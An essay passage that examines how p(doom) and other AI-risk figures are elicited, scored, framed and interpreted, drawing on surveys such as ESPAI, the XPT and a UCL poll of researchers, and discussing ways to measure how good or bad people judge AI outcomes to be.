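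Other readers found the question as unclear as the one it replaces. They asked whose policy it meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. One defender compared it to asking how to fix a door, which people answer without objecting that a new hinge will only probably work. A critic replied that it was more like asking in 1920 what minimum policy would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years.

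The ambiguity of "prevent" is a serious problem for describing a stance, because each person has to choose their own risk threshold. Two people with identical beliefs could name different policies because one would tolerate a 10% risk of extinction and the other only 1%. Asking for the probability of extinction under each of two or three named policies would separate people's beliefs from their risk tolerance.

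Critics also say that many people who state a p(doom) are really reporting the risk if nobody acts. Others include the precautions they expect. Suppose that two people share the beliefs in the earlier slowdown example, a risk of 20% without a slowdown and 5% with one. The first reports 20%. The second is 90% sure that a slowdown will happen and reports

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

Someone may give a low probability of doom because they expect AI development to slow down. They sound relaxed, and a listener could wrongly conclude that they see little need for a slowdown.

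Some critics call any unconditional p(doom) fatalistic because it treats a choice that humanity will make as an event outside its control. Defenders reply that people sensibly ask whether their country will win a war, although that also depends on what its citizens do. One defender added that their own best and worst choices would change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. This is a good answer for most people, but not for the head of an AI company or a government. If such a leader predicts that rivals will never slow down, the rivals may conclude that the leader won't either, which could make them less likely to slow down.

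Critics also say that people use the number as a group badge. Yudkowsky compares it to an astrological sign. *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls it a shibboleth, a word that identifies members of a group, and says some people use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong. If so, the figure would partly reflect group membership. But the essay describes itself as "complete speculation", and neither critic offers data on how often this happens. A commenter also doubted that dropping the term would help, arguing that the belief that AI may well kill everyone is a much stronger badge than any abbreviation. The labels "doomer" and "optimist" are at least as open to this criticism, since they name the groups outright.

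Defenders of p(doom) reply that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no more precise than "my p(doom) is 50%", and doesn't distinguish 2% from 90%. The critics' best answer is that nobody mistakes "worried" for a measurement, whereas two people can compare 40% with 50% without noticing that they mean different events. That is a reason to ask which event each person means, but not to go back to labels, which would require even more follow-up questions.

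*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the number as a way to start a conversation. If an employee of an AI company says less than 1%, the writer explains the basic arguments, and if the employee says 80%, they discuss what someone in that position should do. An interviewer who regularly asks guests for their p(doom) likewise cares only about large differences, such as that between the physicist Max Tegmark, who said more than 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said less than 0.1%. Differences that large usually reflect different beliefs. But Alice and Bob were 85 points apart and expected nearly the same future, so asking what each person means by doom is still worthwhile.

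## How far stated probabilities can be trusted

Two people who mean the same thing by doom may give different probabilities if the question formats differ. In one experiment, a new question format lowered the public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million. To interpret a stated probability, we need to know how researchers collected it and whether anyone can check it.

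### Collecting and combining answers

In many surveys, including ESPAI, people enter their own percentage. This is quick, but people favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and few would think to enter 0.0003%. Pollsters can offer bins instead, such as "under 1%", "1% to 5%" and "over 5%". Bins suit people who are uncomfortable with exact figures, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million must choose the same bin as someone who thinks it is 0.9%. The choice of bins may also suggest which answers are normal.

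In the "1 in X" format, people fill in X, so 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million are equally easy to write. But the same probability can feel different in different formats. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wrote that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, while a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high.

Researchers have to turn many answers into one figure, and the method matters when the answers vary widely. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean is 11.2%, and most of that comes from the last person. If that person answered 90% instead, the mean would rise to 19.2% and the median would stay at 1%.

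The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is about 0.5%. It is sensitive to very low answers, and a single 0% would make it 0. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of forecasts from the XPT, excludes zeros when comparing such averages. This avoids the problem but leaves out the least worried people.

The median is usually the best description of a typical respondent. The mean may be more useful to a decision-maker who doesn't know which of the five to believe, because even a one-in-five chance that the most worried person is right matters a great deal. Neither figure shows how much the respondents agree. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier work in which Americans estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A journalist could truthfully report either the most common answer, which was about 1%, or the median,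 which was around 15%.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, rewards people for saying what they believe. Suppose that a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. If they report 10%, they should expect a score of

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening should expect a Brier score of 0.09 if they report 10%, 0.10 if they report 0% to sound reassuring, and 0.13 if they report 30% to sound alarming. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

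*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two components of the Brier score in its instructions for language models. Calibration means that events a forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration but no resolution.

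Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction in the ordinary way, because nobody would be left to do it if extinction happened. If humanity survives, and forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, where lower is better. This is only weak evidence that the 1% forecast was better, because a 10% forecast also implies a 90% chance of survival. Forecasters can collect a reward only if humanity survives, so anyone who cared only about the reward would do best to say 0%, whatever they believed.

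Researchers can look at how well the same people forecast nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts of the XPT's 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, and the two groups' track records give little reason to prefer either estimate.

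Even a forecaster who clearly outperforms others on short-range questions might be no better than them at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The announcement shouldn't make anyone more worried about aliens, because skill at predicting elections probably doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings.

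They also argue that a track record cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If they answered different sets of questions, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the more accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

Much of that number is needed to average out luck in which questions each forecaster gets. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%. Some exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, their estimates were probably too high, because that result would have only a 5% chance if they were right. Exaggeration can therefore be detected for rare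 events that come in large numbers, but there are no events similar to extinction to count.

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said he wants to use rare events with known frequencies to improve questions that ask for probabilities. For instance, researchers can ask people in several formats how likely an American is to die from a bee sting and see which format produces the most accurate answers. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats worked better than others.

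Another approach is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. Forecasts of the smaller losses can be checked against what happens. They may also help us assess the larger risks, though a system that predicts costly accidents well could still be bad at predicting the end of civilisation.

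### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT also used reciprocal scoring, a substitute for ordinary scoring that didn't require waiting until 2100. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and could earn bonuses for accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

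The method assumes that people who make more effort get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way of guessing what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for extinction caused by AI, because there is so little evidence to study. The second may fail in any later tournament, because participants could repeat the medians that the XPT published.

In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower probabilities of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the most accurate fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the accurate predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments best.

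A less flattering explanation is that people often assume others think as they do, so those with typical views will predict the group well without understanding anyone's arguments. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 32% will probably overestimate the probabilities other people give, and would look inaccurate even if they were right about the danger.

Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of several hundred experts. One question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid progress) as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

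*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out a mismatch between the survey question and the institute's report. The institute then corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The average share that the expert should expect is

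0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

A second expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance, but expects only 40% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 8% to choose it if it doesn't. This expert would also answer 24%, even though the first gave rapid progress only a 20% chance.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores predictions by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average. If it used absolute error instead, the first expert should answer 10%, since they think there is an 80% chance that only a tenth of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. At least one respondent admitted answering as if the question had asked for a probability, and there were probably others.

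The institute used the complicated wording because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. A survey could get both a belief and a checkable prediction by asking for the probability and then the expected vote.

### How the format changes the answer

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive in one of two formats. Half got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The others got three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability that such machines would be feasible by each date. A consistent person's answers in both formats would lie on the same curve, so the format should make no difference.

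Grace and colleagues found that the framing of the question made a large difference. The group given fixed probabilities and asked for years reached a 50% chance at 17 years, while the group given fixed years and asked for probabilities reached it at 34. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether such machines were more likely than not within 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round of the survey, found effects of this framing in all its prediction questions and in pilot studies.

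The survey team averages the answers from the two formats because nobody knows which is more accurate. This is a sensible compromise, but the average may not match any respondent's actual belief.

Changing the wording from "task" to "occupation" made even more difference. When the survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so the second date should be about the same as the first or earlier. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising, but point out that the questions also differed in other ways. The occupation question came after questions about four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and left out an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

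Comparisons between years are more reliable if the wording stays the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years. The researchers' forecasts had therefore moved earlier, although the survey could not establish the exact date they expected.

The largest known effect of response format on extinction estimates comes from a public survey that accompanied the XPT, with 912 college graduates recruited online. When they gave percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first thought the organisers could have simply surveyed people online instead.

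In a follow-up, the same people saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then completed a "1 in X" statement. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The AI estimate is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

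This change can reverse a decision. Tom, the invented person who would accept at most a 1% risk, would refuse to build superintelligence at a 2% risk but would build it at a risk of 1 in 30 million.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change had more effect. It also doesn't show that the lower numbers are better. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the lowest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant that the risk is very small and used the list to see what a very small number looks like.

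A fairer test would use four versions of the question, combining each format (percentages or "1 in X") with either very rare or moderately rare examples. In September 2024 Karger said that nobody had yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. Another employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on both groups, because the experts already had views on the topics and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that, compared with six orders of magnitude, even an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enormous.

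AI Impacts considers whether ESPAI respondents who say 5% could likewise mean a tiny probability. Its *FAQ* argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are even harder to explain this way. It adds that people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers, even though they were more likely to have seen other examples of rare events.

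The argument about rounding is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The argument about people who have thought a lot about the subject is better, though they may have chosen to think about it because they were worried. Some ESPAI respondents who answered 5% may therefore have meant only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", though answers of 20% or 50% are hard to interpret that way.

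The word "unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put that risk at about 15%.

### What AI researchers worry about most

Asking people for the probability of an outcome also chooses the topic for them. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London instead asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk.

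The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team read the answers and assigned each one to up to three of 51 categories.

| Most worrying thing about AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
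| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The last three categories are close to what ESPAI means by extinction or disempowerment. Together they cover at most 8.4% of answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the existential category alone doesn't capture all the concern, since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

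The UCL result can be consistent with ESPAI, in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe, because researchers gave a probability in ESPAI but named their single greatest worry in the UCL survey. If every researcher gave extinction a 5% chance and worried more about misinformation, the ESPAI median would be 5% and nobody in the UCL survey would be most worried about extinction. ESPAI's own ratings of concern are consistent with this explanation, since false information worried more researchers than any other scenario on its list.

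The combination is still odd, because a 5% chance that about 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and the harm from fake videos is unlikely to outweigh that. Some researchers may have been thinking of disempowerment without deaths, or of a time too remote to trouble them. Others may find it easier to worry about harm they can already see. Many may also not really believe the 5%, at least not in the way they believe that people misuse chatbots.

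O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for a framing that reveals little about the diversity of their views. The first criticism is fair if readers take the figures as reliable forecasts. The second is less fair, because ESPAI shows very wide disagreement, but its extinction questions don't let respondents say that something else matters more.

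O'Donovan and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the question did not define AGI. Knowing what worries a person most is little help in estimating how likely they think other outcomes are.

The two surveys' results probably differ more because of the questions they asked than because of who answered. AI Impacts points out that its survey, ESPAI, had a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, give their rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, as ESPAI's 15% roughly does. The UCL survey also didn't pay participants, and it drew on a broader population that included people who apply AI in other fields. To find out how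 answers to the two questions relate, a survey would have to ask the same researchers both, with the open-ended question first so that the mention of extinction couldn't influence their answers to it.

### The case against relying on the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic, and think all of them fail for extinction by AI. One is to count past cases, but there are none. Another is to work out the risk from a theory, but there is no suitable theory for AI. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because small impacts are common and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones happen.

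That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the XPT, where a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. These experts had all spent months on the tournament, and the reasons they wrote down were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

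Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that governments have to justify policies that burden people, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly, and can't do so with a number that reasonable people are free to reject. They accept forecasting as an academic activity and think it may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out using probabilities to describe what someone believes.

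Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and then spend their careers among others who agree. Scoring may also push estimates up. The logarithmic rule, a common alternative to the Brier score, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% for an event that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an uncertain forecaster will choose the higher end of their range.

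The point about recruitment is plausible, but the one about scoring doesn't necessarily show a bias. Someone who finds 0.1% and 10% equally credible should report the average, 5.05%, under any proper scoring rule, and should use the same number when deciding what to do. That average is about half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one.

Harford is more concerned with why people make predictions, which they do to start conversations, attract attention and improve their reputations, as well as to help with decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power without thinking seriously about what form it would take. The forecast could have been perfect and still left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government cannot work out from a p(doom) of 10% which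 disaster to prepare for.

Others argue that many researchers have no probability of extinction in mind until someone asks for one. No published survey appears to test this directly. Nearly all of ESPAI's respondents answered the question, but people can answer without having held a view beforehand. The median was 5% even among those who had thought little about the subject, which could mean that people give 5% when they have no estimate. A survey could test whether researchers already hold an estimate by offering "I have no estimate" as an answer and by asking the same people again a month later.

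One can defend stated probabilities without claiming that they are accurate. AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting researchers' guesses. First, people had often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, and even rough guesses show that this is false. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding to rush or regulate a technology means assuming something about the size of its benefits and harms. If so, it is better to state the guess openly so that others can criticise it.

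A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued in the comments on AI Snake Oil that if forecasts are too unreliable to show that strict policies are necessary, they are also too unreliable to show that such policies are unnecessary. The reader was happy for governments to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities for one-time events. In response to the common complaint that a precise number implies a lot of knowledge, Alexander argues that a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, although we know much more about the first. The number describes how likely heads is relative to tails, and people can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

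He also points to forecasting teams such as Samotsvety, which assign percentages to one-off political events. Events to which they give 17% happen about 17% of the time, and someone who traded on their percentages would do better than someone who traded on random ones. He thinks it would be strange to accept this and still refuse to call the percentages probabilities.

This defence of one-off probabilities is convincing in general but less so for extinction, because the evidence comes from questions whose answers are now known. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about a Mars landing or a president's impeachment. He also says that someone with no knowledge should give a 50% chance to AI destroying the world, but that figure depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. With three outcomes (extinction, disempowerment and neither), the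 same reasoning would give each a third.

### Words and ranges

If people stopped using numbers, they would have to use words, which are more ambiguous. Alexander gives the example of an engineer who says that landing people on Mars by 2050 is "very unlikely". The same phrase could describe a trip to Pluto or to another galaxy, so listeners would have to keep asking questions to find out whether the engineer meant 5% or one in a billion.

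Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, describes an exercise in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in their expression of probability and gave the percentage they thought each one meant. The officers, who read intelligence reports as part of their work, broadly agreed about "better than even", but their readings of most other expressions varied widely. President Kennedy's misunderstanding of "fair chance" before the Bay of Pigs invasion was therefore not unusual.

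A probability can be given as a range, which is more precise than a word but less precise than a single number. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. Someone who can't choose between 2% and 15% can report both as limits and say that nothing they know favours one figure in that range over another. A range can also distinguish Alexander's two coins. A person would give exactly 50% for heads on the fair coin, but could give a range from 0% to 100% for the coin that might be biased to any degree.

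A range is sometimes enough for a decision. A person might put the risk of catastrophe from building superintelligence between 2% and 15%. If the highest risk they would accept is 20%, they should go ahead whichever figure is right, and if it is 1%, they should refuse. Only a threshold inside the range, such as 10%, leaves the decision open. They then need more evidence or another rule, such as acting on the highest figure in the range.

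Critics of ranges reply that people eventually have to act, and that they then behave as if they had settled on one number. The ends of a range may also depend on the format of the question as much as a single estimate does. Combining the college graduates' answers from both formats in the XPT's survey would give a range for extinction by AI of 1 in 30 million to 2%, which is too wide to guide most decisions.

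A person can give more detail by saying how plausible they find each part of the range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but prefers to show a whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Someone torn between 0.1% and 10% may still be right to use the average for a single decision. But the distribution better describes what they believe, because their average is about the same as that of someone who is sure the risk is about 5%.

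Surveys could easily collect ranges by asking for the lowest and highest reasonable figures along with the best estimate. A highest figure from Hubinger, for instance, would have made his "more than 10%" much more informative. Surveys would have to define "reasonable", because some people would give limits they were 50% sure of and others limits they were 99% sure of.

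## Asking people what outcomes are worth

People's probabilities for the outcomes of advanced AI don't show how good or bad they think each outcome would be. Health economists developed methods for asking people to put such values into numbers, for questions like how bad it is to lose one's sight. Hardly anyone has used these methods to ask about AI. Thousands of AI researchers have given a probability of extinction, but no published survey seems to have asked them how much worse extinction would be than disempowerment, or how much better a world without disease would be than this one.

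### The standard gamble

The standard gamble measures the value of an outcome by the risk a person would run to avoid it. The world as it is gets a utility of 100 and extinction a utility of 0. An outcome between them might be comfortable disempowerment, in which people are healthy and safe but machines make every important decision forever. An interviewer offers a choice between this outcome for certain and a gamble that keeps the world as it is with probability q and otherwise kills everyone. The interviewer varies q until the person finds the two options equally good, and the utility of disempowerment is then 100 × q.

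Alice and Bob, the imaginary pair who both expected disempowerment but disagreed about how bad it would be, would give different answers. If Alice can't decide when q is 30% and Bob can't decide when it is 95%, their utilities for disempowerment are 30 and 95.

For an outcome better than the present, the present becomes the certain option, and the gamble is between the better outcome and extinction. A person who can't decide when the better outcome has a two-thirds chance gives it a utility of 150, because 2/3 × 150 = 100. The answer also shows that their risk threshold for that outcome is one in three. If Alice and Bob both give 150 to a flourishing world under human control, and both think that building superintelligence would lead to it with a 10% chance and to disempowerment with a 90% chance, building is worth

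Alice: 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 30 = 42

Bob: 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 95 = 100.5

Bob slightly prefers building to the world as it is, and Alice is strongly against it.

Some outcomes may be worse than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes futures in which vast numbers of beings, possibly artificial ones, suffer terribly. To measure how bad someone considers such a future, the interviewer offers a choice between certain extinction and a gamble that leads to either the present or the suffering. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the present is 100, someone who finds the two options equally good when the present has an 80% chance gives the suffering a utility of −400, because 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−400) = 0.

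The method's main weakness is that its results also depend on a person's attitude to risk. Suppose Alice is cautious in Buchak's sense and squares the probability of the better result. She is indifferent when q² is 0.3, so q is about 55%. The interviewer would record a utility of 55 instead of 30 and conclude that she minds disempowerment much less than she does.

An online vote, *Should we build ASI*, is close to a single question from a standard gamble. Voters are to suppose that experts can build superintelligence and are confident of a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of extinction. Because the probabilities are fixed, a person's own p(doom) should not affect the answer, although some voters may not believe the figures. A yes shows only that the person's threshold is at least 10%. Finding the threshold would require repeating the question with other probabilities.

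### Trade-offs in years, lives and money

People can also trade years of life. If someone finds 20 years in a world transformed by AI as good as 40 years in today's world, each year there is worth two of ours. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes weights of this kind. The 33% limit on acceptable risk, for a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, assumes that life stays as good as it is now. If life becomes twice as good, the limit rises to

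1 − 40 / (2 × 60) = 67%

How someone compares outcomes that kill different numbers of people can show how much weight they give to future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would find the step from the first outcome to the second worse than the step from the second to the third. He himself thought the second step was worse, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

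Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States a version of this question in which 80% of people die in the middle outcome. They varied the description at random. The table gives the share who found the last step worse, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
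|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to have been thinking of the victims, and fewer did so when the victims were zebras or when nobody died. The answers also depend on beliefs about the future. In a separate study of 183 Americans by the same team, those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51). An optimist about humanity's prospects may have a lower risk threshold than a pessimist, because the optimist thinks there is more to lose.

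The question measures value only roughly. Someone who counts only deaths thinks extinction is 1.25 times as bad as losing 80% of people. If someone instead thinks going from 80% dead to extinction is worse than going from no deaths to 80% dead, they must think extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 80%. Their answer doesn't show whether they think it is three times as bad or a million times.

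Willingness-to-pay questions measure the value of an outcome in money. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction from any cause. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% that participants thought the world already spends. To turn 11% into a value, we would need to know how much people thought the spending would reduce the risk. If they expected a year's spending to remove one percentage point of risk, they value avoiding extinction at at least 11 years of the world's income. If they expected it to remove ten points, that minimum falls to 1.1 years.

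### Asking for the highest acceptable risk

A simpler method is to ask people directly what risk they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

Refusing this offer implies that the loss is more than 99 times as large as the gain. Even if we ignore climate change, the loss would have to equal at least 1,980 years of life per person. People have only about 40 years left on average, so the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows a 33% risk for the same 20 years. The Australians who refused may have counted something besides their own remaining years, such as future generations, or been extremely cautious. They may also have doubted that AI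 would deliver the benefits, in which case their answer partly reflects a belief about AI.

In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high, yet up to half of the respondents would apparently accept it in return for large benefits. The two questions are not strictly comparable, since one concerns a single flight and the other a catastrophe, and few people know the figure for aviation. Still, the aviation question and the trade-off would give very different estimates of a person's risk threshold.

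Governments face the same question when they regulate dangerous technologies. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's advantages against its harms. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for advanced AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, without established thresholds, industry laboratories and AI safety organisations have applied their own risk tolerances, and that the public should decide democratically how much risk to accept. Surveys like the Australian one could inform that decision, but they would need to specify the catastrophe and offer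 more than one level of risk.

### How fast people want AI to arrive

Some researchers survey experts about how fast AI should be developed, which is a less direct measure of their values. In the survey that found the tool and agent worldviews, Field also asked when we should build AGI. The options were "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", but there was little agreement within or between professions.

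Someone who answers "never" may think that AGI would kill everyone, or may expect it to be safe but still not want machines to outdo humans at science. Beliefs seem to explain part of the variation in answers, which correlated strongly with how seriously people took the risks. Field could have separated beliefs from values by also asking, for example, when people would want AGI if the risk of catastrophe were known to be 1%.

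The 2023 round of ESPAI asked researchers which worldwide rate of AI progress over the following five years would make them most optimistic about the future of humanity. Grace and colleagues report that 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In total, 35% chose slower progress and 39% chose faster progress, but most respondents chose either the current speed or a modest change.

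The question included the assumption that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the worry that a careful developer who slows down would lose to a careless one, but answers still depend on beliefs about what people would do with the extra time. A researcher who expects a slowdown to produce better safety methods may choose "somewhat slower", while another with the same values may choose the current speed because they expect the time to be wasted.

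The word "optimistic" is another problem because respondents have to judge what would improve humanity's prospects, which may differ from what they want. A researcher with a serious illness might want much faster progress for their own sake and still think slower progress would be better for humanity. The answers are also relative to the speed of progress in October 2023, so someone who answered "somewhat faster" then may find the present pace too fast without having changed their values.

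### How reliable the values are

People's ratings of how good or bad an outcome would be often don't reflect how much is at stake. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,100 people rated how likely various developments were within ten years and, separately, how good or bad they would be. A study of stances needs to separate these ratings, but respondents rated the destruction of humanity as less bad than some much smaller harms. On a scale where negative numbers are bad, AI "is misused by criminals" averaged −66%, "knows my secrets" −46% and "destroys humanity" −43%.

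Few people can think that the end of humanity would be better than an AI that knows their secrets. Respondents thought criminal misuse likely and the destruction of humanity unlikely, and some may have rated events as less bad because they considered them far-fetched. That would mean that beliefs about probability affected the values after all. A rating scale also has a worst possible score, so anyone who gives that score to criminal misuse cannot rate extinction as worse.

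Coleman and colleagues tried to correct this insensitivity. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. When people first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, their median for extinction fell to 9.5%. This is still far too high if lives count equally. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who would make saving the city the top priority at a 10% risk should do the same for humanity at about 0.001%.

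Although the extra question halved the stated threshold, it had no detectable effect on how participants ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. People therefore don't seem to use these thresholds to set priorities. Their answers also varied with the question's format. In one of the team's samples, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order. Doubt that the risk can be reduced is unlikely to explain the low ranking, since 92% of the first sample thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly.

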